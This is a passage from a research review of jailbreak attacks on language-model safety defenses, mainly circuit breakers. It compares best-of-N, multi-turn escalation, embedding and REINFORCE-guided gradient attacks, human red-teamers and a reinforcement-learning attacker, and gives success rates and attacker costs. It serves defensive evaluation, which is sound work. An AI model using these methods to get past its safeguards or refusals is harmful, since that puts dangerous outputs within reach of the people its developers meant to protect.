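Hughes and colleagues found similar slopes for many models, but widely varying values of $a$. Circuit breakers may be an exception, because their slope differs slightly from Llama 3's. The researcher who pointed this out contrasted it with adversarial training against many-shot jailbreaks (prompts filled with examples of compliance), which lowers the curve without changing its slope.

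The slope is weak evidence, though. False successes flattened the end of the Llama 3 curve, which distorts the slope used for comparison. More fundamentally, if the exponent rises with $N$, as Biroli found, even a defense that lowers every attempt's chance of success by the same factor changes the slope measured over a given range. Suppose each attempt on a model has a 1% chance of success and a defense cuts this to 0.1%. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the measured exponent is about 4.0 without the defense and 0.7 with it.

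*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) gives better evidence that the chance stays above zero. To give a model several independent ways to refuse, Coalson and Hong train it to refuse with its refusal direction removed, then find the direction it uses next. They repeat this for up to ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. They compare this method with DeepRefusal, which removes a refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, and with three other defenses. The table gives best-of-N success rates in percent.

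| | Llama-2-7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama-2-7B, 7,200 | Gemma-2-2B, 1,200 | Gemma-2-2B, 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.4 | 98 | 73.9 | 82 |
| Extra refusal training | 40.7 | 58 | 7.8 | 12 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 17.3 | 22 | 32.9 | 48 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.6 | 20 | 6.0 | 10 |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7 | 24 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Fail-closed training | 8.4 | 14 | 7.5 | 12 |

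All the defenses cut the success rate substantially, but none reduced it to zero. Even latent adversarial training let some attacks through, although best-of-N had failed against it with 512 attempts in the IHO team's comparison, which used a different base model. On Gemma, extra refusal training, which only changes the training data, did as well as fail-closed training. Some of these results may be due to the models refusing more prompts of all kinds. The fail-closed models complied with harmless prompts 82.1% of the time on average, while the other defended models complied 66% to 70% of the time.

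The full curves seem to level off, but this is probably an artifact of resampling rather than a sign that some requests are unbreakable. The curve for fail-closed training on Llama, for instance, rises only from 13.9% at 6,000 attempts to 14.0% at 7,200. Coalson and Hong used the official best-of-N code, and the method that Hughes and colleagues describe draws its curves by resampling the recorded attempts. In a resampled run, a request can break earlier than it did in the original but never later, and a request that never broke can't break at all, so the curve has to flatten near the end whatever the defense.

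### Resending a prompt that worked

Successful variants owe something to their wording and something to lucky sampling, and resending them helps to show how much. A best-of-N run stops at variant $v$ with probability proportional to its chance of success, $p(v)$. With $\bar p$ again the average over all variants of a request, the expected success rate on resending is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(v)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p(v)]} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(v)]}{\bar p}.$$

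If all variants are equally likely to work, $r$ equals $\bar p$, and if each variant either always works or never does, $r$ is 1.

At temperature 1, the resending test by Hughes and colleagues gave rates of 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% for Claude 3 Opus, 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 24% for GPT-4o, 15.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These six figures average 29%, though the paper gives the overall average as 20%, 30% and 32% in different places. The rates are far above the typical $\bar p$. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half of the requests took more than about 250 attempts to break, so their $\bar p$ was well under 1%.

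At temperature 0, most of the prompts that had broken a model worked either nearly every time or almost never. Their average success rate was 52% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a harmful answer was the model's default for roughly half of the prompts that had broken Claude and about one in seven of those that had broken Gemini. The rest had succeeded through an unlikely sample.

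The relative importance of wording and sampling therefore differs between models. Hughes and colleagues give no resampling figures for the circuit-breaker model, where they would be most useful. A low $r$ on that model would suggest that resampling the same prompt can change whether the model refuses, while a high $r$ would suggest that certain prompts get around the defense.

Biroli reports related evidence from undefended models. A linear readout of the activations at the end of an altered prompt, before the model wrote anything, explained 69% of the variation in success (on a log scale) between variants of the same request. In all five models tested, the readout worked best 80% to 95% of the way through the layers. Much of the difference between good and bad variants therefore exists before sampling begins.

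The same theory predicts how much an attacker gains from sampling several answers to each variant. At first, another answer to the same variant helps almost as much as a new variant, but the benefit fades once the number of answers nears $e^{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average barrier shared by all variants of a request. With the fitted values, $e^{\mu}$ is about 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 to 9 for the two Qwen chat models and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. Beyond that number of answers, an attacker gains more by changing the prompt.

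Sampling can contribute a lot to the success of attacks that seem to work by finding better wording. Beyer and colleagues found that many common prompt optimization methods have little effect on how harmful the model's answers are.

### Forms of text that training misses

If a defense lowered every attack's chance of success by the same factor, the order of difficulty would stay the same. The low rank correlations between the circuit-breaker model and the others are evidence against this. Random variation limits how high such correlations can go. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the correlations between runs were only 0.78 and 0.86. The usual correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are therefore close to the highest we could expect, while those for circuit breakers, at 0.3 to 0.5, are well below that.

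Nearly half of the requests never succeeded on the circuit-breaker model, so they are tied for last in the ranking. Ties alone probably don't explain the low correlation, because half of the requests also never succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the paper singles out the circuit-breaker model. The defense may have made the requests more equal in difficulty, which would give luck more influence on their order. A second run on the same model would test this, since a real new order should show up again.

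Even if the new order is real, it reflects subject matter more than form. It fits the uneven protection Zou and colleagues found across categories of harm.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack mentioned earlier, which builds on the model's own replies. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than against the original Llama. The automated scores didn't always match the researchers' own judgments of success, so the researchers produced five successful conversations by hand to study more closely.

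One experiment kept the final harmful answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The model read the whole conversation, just the last few exchanges, or a plain harmful request instead. If the representation behind a harmful output did not depend on the attack, the activations on the answer would be similar in each case.

To compare the activations, the researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish harmful from harmless text token by token. They trained it on layer 20 activations from 2,400 request-and-answer pairs in the circuit breaker set and 2,400 in the retain set. Layer 20 is one of the layers where rerouting acts. The network classified 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly, but this may overstate its accuracy because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which could put parts of the same answer in both the training and test data.

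The activations on the answer shifted toward those for the circuit breaker set when it followed a plain harmful request, but mostly overlapped with those for the retain set when the same words followed the full conversation. The share of tokens that the classifier labeled harmful fell as the researchers restored more of the conversation, usually with a sharp drop when they added the second-to-last exchange. A conversation about firearms was an exception, perhaps because the circuit breaker set has few similar examples. Putting the conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the effect depends on the preceding text rather than the number of turns.

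This is good evidence that context can move harmful text outside the region that rerouting learned to disrupt. It is less clear that this shift caused the attacks to succeed, because the five conversations included no failed attacks for comparison and the same trend appeared in the original Llama.

Coalson and Hong tested cause and effect with a different attack and model. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing parts of it, succeeded 82% of the time on a Gemma-2-9B model with extra refusal training and cut activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation during generation lowered the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Here the unusual form clearly worked by failing to activate refusal, though extra refusal training is not a representation-level defense.

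A prompt in an unusual form works only if the model can still interpret it. In the same paper, two standard text encodings and removing all vowels succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average, even against undefended models.

The random misspellings in best-of-N are a milder change than a long conversation. In the test by Simko and colleagues, random capitals reduced the effect of circuit breakers on the activations by only about a quarter. If training had missed one kind of alteration, that alteration should work on many different requests. Hughes and colleagues tested this by applying 480 random combinations of audio changes to every spoken request. No combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests on either Gemini model. This suggests that best-of-N succeeds more because particular alterations happen to work on particular requests than because one alteration works on many. Text attacks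 on circuit breakers may behave differently, since these models had no representation-level defense and the input was audio.

### When every attempt redraws the decision

The July 2026 study *Depth, Not Breadth* examines defenses whose decisions are random. SAGE produces its assessment and the answer in a single generation, so the assessment is also sampled. A separate classifier such as Llama Guard 3 classifies the request before the model answers. The main attack, the structural disguise described earlier, sends the same text in all 100 attempts at a request, so the attempts differ only through sampling.

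This attack broke 12 requests in 100 on Gemma-2-9B, although SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts. The classifier let more attempts through, but the attack broke about as many requests because resending a blocked prompt almost never helped. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B as the protected model, the classifier let through all 100 copies of the prompt for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for only 4.

To measure how much SAGE's randomness helped the attacker, the researchers repeated the attack with the protected model at temperature 0. The table gives the number of requests broken, out of 100, at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

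| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE (checks and answers in one generation) | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| LLM Self Defense (same model checks its finished answer) | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 | – |
| SelfDefend (separate model checks the request) | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |
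| Llama Guard 3 (separate classifier) | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 | – |

(SAGE's 59 and 12 differ from the 67 and 15 given earlier because the researchers had since corrected an error in the attack.)

Removing randomness also makes an undefended model harder to break, so the study subtracts that effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing randomness reduced the number of broken requests by 73% with SAGE and by 14% with no defense, a difference of 59 percentage points. For the four models in table order, the differences were 59, 82, 76 and 29 points with SAGE, and 25, 8, −5 and 2 points with SelfDefend. The gap between the two defenses was statistically clear on the three smaller models but not on the 70B model.

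At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely answer, so any defense that leaves a small chance of harm on many requests will look nearly perfect. A large fall in attack success at that setting therefore doesn't prove that a sampled check is to blame. Comparing SAGE with SelfDefend is more informative because their average success rates per attempt were similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 4.7% of attempts succeeded against SAGE and 3.7% against SelfDefend, in separate rounds of the study. SAGE's failures were spread over many more requests, and most of those requests were safe at temperature 0.

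The attack also depends on the unusual structure of the request, since redrawing the decision alone lets few requests through. When the researchers sent plain requests 100 times each to Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE redrew its assessment every time, and only 7 requests got through. Changing the structure of the requests, while keeping the text identical across attempts, raised that to 67. Also paraphrasing the request on each attempt raised it to 74, a difference that could be chance. The unusual structure gave each attempt a small chance of success, and resampling gave the request many such chances.

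Llama Guard 3 had the opposite weakness. With the changed structure, it let through 13 requests when the text stayed the same and 57 when the wording varied. Its decision on a given prompt is fixed, so an attacker gains nothing by resending that prompt but can get a different decision by rewording it.

Neither SAGE nor Llama Guard 3 is a representation-level defense, so applying these results to circuit breakers is an inference. A circuit-breaker model does not produce a separate verdict, but its activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt, much as a classifier's verdict does. Once the model begins to answer, each sampled word changes the later activations, so chance affects the outcome much as it does in SAGE. Circuit breakers could therefore have both weaknesses.

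### An experiment to separate the explanations

The released circuit-breaker model and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct are both open, so the most useful missing measurement would be easy to make. An evaluator could run best-of-N on both models, keep the first successful prompt for each request, and resend it 100 times at temperature 1 and 100 times at temperature 0. Best-of-N succeeded on roughly 83 requests against the circuit-breaker model, so each temperature setting would need about 8,300 answers from that model. At the 1.35 seconds per attempt that the IHO team measured for a similar attack, each setting would take about three hours on one GPU.

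If the prompts succeeded because of random sampling, they should rarely work again at temperature 1 and almost never at temperature 0. If they succeeded because their form gets around the defense, they should keep working at both settings. Comparing each request's success rate on the two models would also show whether the defense lowers all the rates by about the same factor.

Two changes to the defense would then test these causes. To look for a gap in training, a developer could add one form of altered text to the circuit breaker set, retrain, and attack with that form and several others. Training took Zou and colleagues only 20 minutes. If there is a gap, the attack's success rate should fall sharply for the added form and change little for the others. To test redrawing, the developer could add a classifier that reads the activations once, at the end of the prompt, and blocks the answer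 if they look harmful. Resending the same prompt should then help the attacker much less than before, while new variants would still work if they also got past the classifier.

The evaluator also needs to check that the attempts are genuine. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports an audit of 95 of its stored experiments, which found the duplicated attempts described earlier in 6 of the 18 experiments from one round and in some from three earlier rounds. The recommended check, counting distinct answers, could mislead on a circuit-breaker model because its gibberish may differ every time. Counting distinct prompts as well would avoid this problem.

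## Attacks designed for the defense and the claims they overturned

Best-of-N is not tailored to circuit breakers, but other researchers have designed attacks that are, after studying the defense or the tests its designers ran. The first of these attacks required the model's weights, so a customer could not have used them, but they showed that some of the low success rates published in June 2024 were due to weak attacks. Later attacks using text prompts had similar success.

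### The embedding attack

An embedding attack uses gradients to adjust the model's input vectors instead of choosing real tokens. Zou and colleagues had reported that it succeeded 9.6% of the time on the rerouted Llama-3-8B and 15.7% of the time on the rerouted Mistral-7B. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler raised both rates to 100%.

They left the models unchanged and made three changes to the attack: they used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into steps), started the search from different text, and generated more answers per request. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, include the result in the standard that new representation-level defenses have to meet.

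The extra answers make the attack partly like best-of-N, since each one gives the attack another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to make a mistake. A stricter judge greatly lowered the success rate that Simko and colleagues measured for a similar attack, and it might well lower the 100% rate too.

One objection is that customers of hosted models can submit only text, not vectors. People who have the weights don't need the attack either if they just want forbidden output, because fine-tuning is enough, as tbenthompson pointed out in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*.

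The objection is right about real attackers, but the embedding attack is still useful as a sanity check. In image recognition, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, because they can replace it with a picture of something else. If such an attack usually fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Schwinn and Geisler applied this reasoning to circuit breakers, but acknowledged that it might not transfer directly to language models.

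No input can get a harmful answer from a model that has lost the ability to write one, so if rerouting had erased that ability, a low success rate would have reflected real robustness. The much higher rates from better searches suggest that the model still had the ability and that the original search had failed to find inputs that elicit it.

### Changing the target text

GCG and most other gradient attacks use token forcing, which means they search for a prompt that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its response with one fixed phrase, usually one of agreement. The Confirm Labs post suggests that circuit breakers might be specialized against token forcing, on the grounds that every attack in the original evaluation relied on it. However, PAIR and the handwritten jailbreaks in that evaluation did not.

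For one harmful request, tbenthompson tried four openings. The first three failed, but the fourth worked. It began with the first item of the answer. The post calls this a moderate vulnerability.

A commenter objected that the team had chosen the target using a single example and then tested it on the same one. The attack also needed a person or a second model to write a plausible opening, and the commenter thought developers could easily train against that. The commenter would consider it a very strong result for the defense if circuit breakers made GCG take four times as many runs per success with hand-picked targets.

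tbenthompson replied that finding a working target on the fourth try showed how easy they were to find. He added that he had never seen a model come close to resisting the whole range of possible openings. Another reader thought even a single failure was informative, because a defense like this has to hold in the worst case.

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, explain why it matters which opening words an attack tries to force. For one harmful request, the ordinary Llama-3-8B began its reply with "Here" about four times in a million and with "Sure" about eight times in a quadrillion, so forcing "Sure" is a far harder search. Some well-trained models also produce the forced words and then refuse, so an attack can reach its target almost perfectly without getting a harmful answer.

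Their own attack targets the model's activations. They fine-tune a copy of the target model on 2,500 harmful outputs so that it no longer refuses, and have it begin an answer. They then search for a prompt that makes the original model's activations on that answer match the copy's. The result is a prompt that an attacker can use without access to activations. A second version matches output probabilities instead.

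Matching activations is nearly the reverse of rerouting, so it is a natural attack on circuit breakers. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the attack easily broke the circuit-breaker model, even when the prompt also had to read like fluent text. Thompson and Sklar call these experiments initial, so the result is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it does. On three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-3-8B, the method succeeded on more than 93% of requests.

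### Searching for harm instead of a fixed reply

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the target on many more requests. Ordinary GCG looks for a prompt $\tilde x$ that maximizes the probability of a fixed opening,

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; P(y_{\text{fixed}}\mid \tilde x).$$

Their attack maximizes the expected harmfulness of whatever the model would actually write,

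$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid \tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big],$$

where $R$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, this expectation is the probability of a harmful answer, which is the per-attempt success rate $p$ that determines how best-of-N performs. The search samples answers and scores them. It then favors prompts that make the more harmful answers likelier and the less harmful ones less likely. REINFORCE is the name of the standard reinforcement learning method behind this calculation.

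On the undefended Llama 3 8B, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73%. The table shows the results for the circuit-breaker version.

| What the search aims for | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase of agreement | 200 | 2% |
| A fixed opening chosen to suit the model | 50 | 14% |
| Harmfulness, with a phrase of agreement as a starting example | 200 | 23% |
| Harmfulness, with an opening chosen to suit the model | 50 | 50% |
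| Harmfulness, with a harmful answer from the undefended model | Only those already broken on the undefended model | 50% |

Changing only the opening raised the success rate from 2% to 14%, though on a smaller set of requests. This supports tbenthompson's view that the defense is weaker against other targets, and "moderate" seems a fair description of the difference.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack raised the success rate on circuit breakers from 2% to 50%, but those figures come from different sets of requests. On all 200 requests, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% excludes requests that the attack had failed to break even without the defense. If the remaining set is the 73% that it did break, half of them would be about 37% of the full 200, not the 23% above.

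HarmBench's judge guided the search and also scored the final answers, so some of the success may come from exploiting the judge. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem, but they note that the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers. They scored only the model's single most likely answer to each final prompt. (The paper's "ASR@512" refers to 512 tokens of text and has nothing to do with 512 attempts.)

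Geisler and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama 3 8B by changing tokens at random, without gradients, and using the new objective to choose which changes to keep. This attack beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, and they suggest a link with the success of best-of-N, a brute-force method. Knowing which attempt came closest to working seems to help more than knowing the gradient, and an attacker can partly judge how close an attempt came without seeing inside the model.

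### People in conversation

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them. The red-teamers used a chat interface and saw only text. They could choose among three temperature settings, but they couldn't write the beginning of the model's reply or edit its earlier answers.

The targets were four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, and the 240 requests came from HarmBench. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get the model to comply with a request. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started over without seeing the first person's work. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third person tried. Red-teamers therefore spent at most 90 minutes on a request.

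The fourth defense, DeRTa, trains a model to refuse at any point in its answer, so it works on outputs rather than internal representations. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attacks succeeded.

| | Circuit breakers | LAT | Cygnet | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, several turns | 51.7 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 87.9 |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.0* | 68.3 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.0* | 29.6 |
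| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0* | 35.0 |
| A language model's prompts, without feedback | 1.7 | 3.8 | – | 16.2 |
| AutoPrompt (an older gradient attack) | 1.2 | 0.0 | – | 23.8 |
| GPTFuzzer (varies human-written jailbreaks) | 0.8 | 0.0 | – | 34.2 |
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0* | 29.6 |
| Average minutes per successful attack | 13.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 12.6 |

\* Figures from the original paper by Zou and colleagues, possibly with a different system prompt.

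The human figures are conservative because an attack counted as a success only if a person judged that the answer fully carried out the request, a reviewer agreed, and GPT-4o then classified it as a success too. On the circuit-breaker model, GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the successes that people had approved. Without that check, the success rate would have been about 58%.

The 51.7% for people nearly matches the 52% that Hughes and colleagues got with best-of-N, but partly by coincidence. The two teams used different selections from HarmBench, and only Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers that contained relevant information. By Li and colleagues' stricter standard, 10,000 random variants would probably have done worse than people did.

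Automated attacks gave the wrong ranking of the defenses' strength. Cygnet's original tests reported a row of zeros for attack success, yet people broke it more often than the plain circuit-breaker model. LAT and circuit breakers looked about equally strong against the six automated attacks, but people broke LAT on 57 more requests. This fits the IHO team's tests, in which LAT resisted random misspellings better than circuit breakers but did worse against several attacks that reworded requests fluently.

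The order in which the red-teamers attacked the models may also have affected the ranking. Their survey comments suggest that they attacked the circuit-breaker model first, then DeRTa, Cygnet and finally LAT. One mentioned a trick that worked well on LAT but that they hadn't thought of while working on Cygnet. Some of the higher rates against the later models could therefore reflect practice. The team also changed over time, with at least six people on each defense.

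Cygnet's 70.4% includes only the 169 requests that people broke before the circuit breaker acted. Gray Swan's chat site ended the conversation as soon as the circuit breaker acted, but the API that Li and colleagues used let it continue. Continuing broke another 17 requests, for a total of 77.5%. Ending the conversation therefore helps only a little, because most successful attacks never triggered the circuit breaker.

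The survey also helps explain how people got past circuit breakers. Several red-teamers said the model reacted to particular words, so they could succeed by avoiding them. Once the model produced gibberish, it kept doing so, and they had to start again or return to an earlier point in the conversation. They found this frustrating, and one objected that the model would also fail people asking ordinary medical questions, which is the over-refusal that tbenthompson had measured.

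About 92% of the successful attacks on the HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but that doesn't prove that several turns were necessary, since nobody had to try with one. The experiment used people instead of software and conversations instead of single prompts, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested automated conversations that escalated gradually, and they still succeeded more than half the time against circuit breakers. Each conversation was limited to ten turns and ten backtracks, in which the attacker withdraws a refused message and tries another. Conversation therefore seems to give an attacker much of the advantage, even without human skill.

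Li and colleagues sent their results to the teams behind the defenses before publication, and they thank Zou and several other defense researchers in the paper. The closest thing to a reply is Zou and colleagues' earlier statement that they designed circuit breakers for single-turn conversations. That would put multi-turn attacks outside what they promised, but the limit is hard to reconcile with their claim that the representation of a harmful answer does not depend on the attack.

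### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They attacked 12 defenses in total, and their success rate against most of the others was above 90%.

The attacker was a language model with no safety training, and it received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. For each request, it ran 32 sessions of five rounds, or 160 attempts. In each round, it wrote a prompt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and then tried again. Reinforcement learning updated the attacker's weights across sessions. If the training repeated the 32 sessions after each update, the number of attempts was higher than 160.

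The score consisted of the verdict of HarmBench's classifier and the defended model's perplexity on a harmful target text, which is higher when the model assigns that text a lower probability. Computing perplexity requires the probabilities of words that the model did not write, and customers of hosted chat services usually can't get those. The 100% figure therefore applies to the middle level of access, in which the attacker sees probabilities as well as text.

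This extra feedback matters most against a strong defense. When every reply is a refusal, a judge may give them all the same score, which leaves the attacker nothing to learn from. Perplexity can still show which refused prompts came closer to working. The IHO attacker of June 2026 had access only to text, and it succeeded on every request against circuit breakers only when the judge's threshold was lenient.

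Nasr and colleagues manually checked their attacks for ones that only exploited the scoring. They had seen this with another defense in the project, where an attacker learned to repeat a target phrase many times because the model tended to echo it.

Their explanation of why circuit breakers failed is less convincing than the result. They classify circuit breakers, along with two prompt-injection defenses, as training on examples of known attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't carry over to new attacks. But Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful text rather than attacks, so that the defense wouldn't depend on particular jailbreaks.

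All of the defenses are trained on a fixed set of text. For circuit breakers, a better explanation is that this set covers harmful answers in only some of the contexts in which a model might write them. A developer who accepted the original explanation would look for a defense that doesn't train on known attacks, but circuit breakers already don't.

Nasr and colleagues also say that adversarial training has given meaningful protection only when it searches for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kind of attack it searches for. LAT searches throughout training for changes to the model's activations, within a size limit. People still got past LAT on three quarters of requests, perhaps because a conversation can move activations further than LAT's training did, or in different directions.

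Attacks tailored to steering defenses and detectors have also succeeded. Chen and colleagues broke AdaSteer with an attack that adapts to its corrections. Derya and Sunar designed attacks for JBShield, a detector that reads activations, and these succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B, where JBShield's developers had reported 0%.

### Access, effort and skill

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large amounts of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all. They would not count a defense as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs could defeat it in a day. The commenter who defended circuit breakers wanted to know how much harder they make an attack. Both questions are reasonable, but a defense that can be broken with a hundred times as much computing power fails by the first standard and may do well by the second.

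Answering the second question requires a rough idea of the resources each attack uses. The table compares the attacks on circuit breakers, but their success rates were measured with different requests and judges, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Access | Effort per request | Skill | Success on circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | Weights, with vectors as input | A gradient search | Moderate | 100% |
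| Activation-guided prompt (Thompson and Sklar) | Weights | A gradient search, plus a fine-tuned copy of the model | High | Worked in initial experiments |
| Search for harm (Geisler and colleagues) | Weights | 500 rounds of 512 candidate prompts | High, but the code is public | 23% |
| Trained attacker (Nasr and colleagues) | Text and probabilities | At least 160 attempts | High | 100% |
| People (Li and colleagues) | Text | Up to 90 minutes | Experienced red-teamers | 51.7% |
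| Automated conversations | Text | Up to ten turns and ten backtracks per conversation | Low, with an existing tool | 54.2% of conversations |
| Best-of-N | Text | Up to 10,000 attempts | Low | 52% |

Only the last two require little in every respect. Best-of-N needs almost no skill but many attempts, which a hosted service could notice. Automated conversations need far fewer messages, but the evidence for them relies on an automated scorer whose scores didn't always match the researchers' judgments.

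Human attacks are expensive for researchers, who have to break hundreds of requests to get a reliable percentage, but a real attacker may want only one answer. That attacker would need closer to 14 minutes, the average for a successful attack on circuit breakers, although some requests would take several failed attempts first. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or between five and six each. If each prompt carried a 1% risk of losing the account, a conversation of that length would carry about a 5% risk, while 10,000 attempts would almost certainly lose the account.

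The effect of the red-teamers' skill is harder to estimate. Nearly all of them had tested at least three leading language models before release, so an ordinary user would probably do worse. But attackers can share what they learn, and when a service has many users, only one of them has to succeed. Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one participant solved each scenario. The search solved 69% of them within 800 queries, and the best individual among those who tried them all solved 75%. Counting a scenario as broken if anyone broke it is a best-of-N measure in which the attempts come from different people.

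The trained attacker is expensive to build, and few people have access to a strong commercial model without safety training. But its cost per request could fall sharply with reuse, as it did for the IHO attacker. Attacks that need the weights are mostly useful for testing, but Thompson and Sklar found that a single prompt optimized on open models also worked on some models they could reach only through text. A white-box search can therefore produce a prompt that a customer could send.

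Activation consistency training is the main defense in this family that has held up against a trained attacker. In its best adaptive result, Shah and colleagues reported an attack success rate of zero on Qwen3-8B, but even there the 95% confidence interval reaches 4% of behaviors. The attacker that broke circuit breakers had at least four times as many attempts as theirs, and it also had the probabilities and a description of the defense. Giving Shah and colleagues' attacker the same advantages would show whether activation consistency training is much stronger than circuit breakers or has only faced a weaker attacker.
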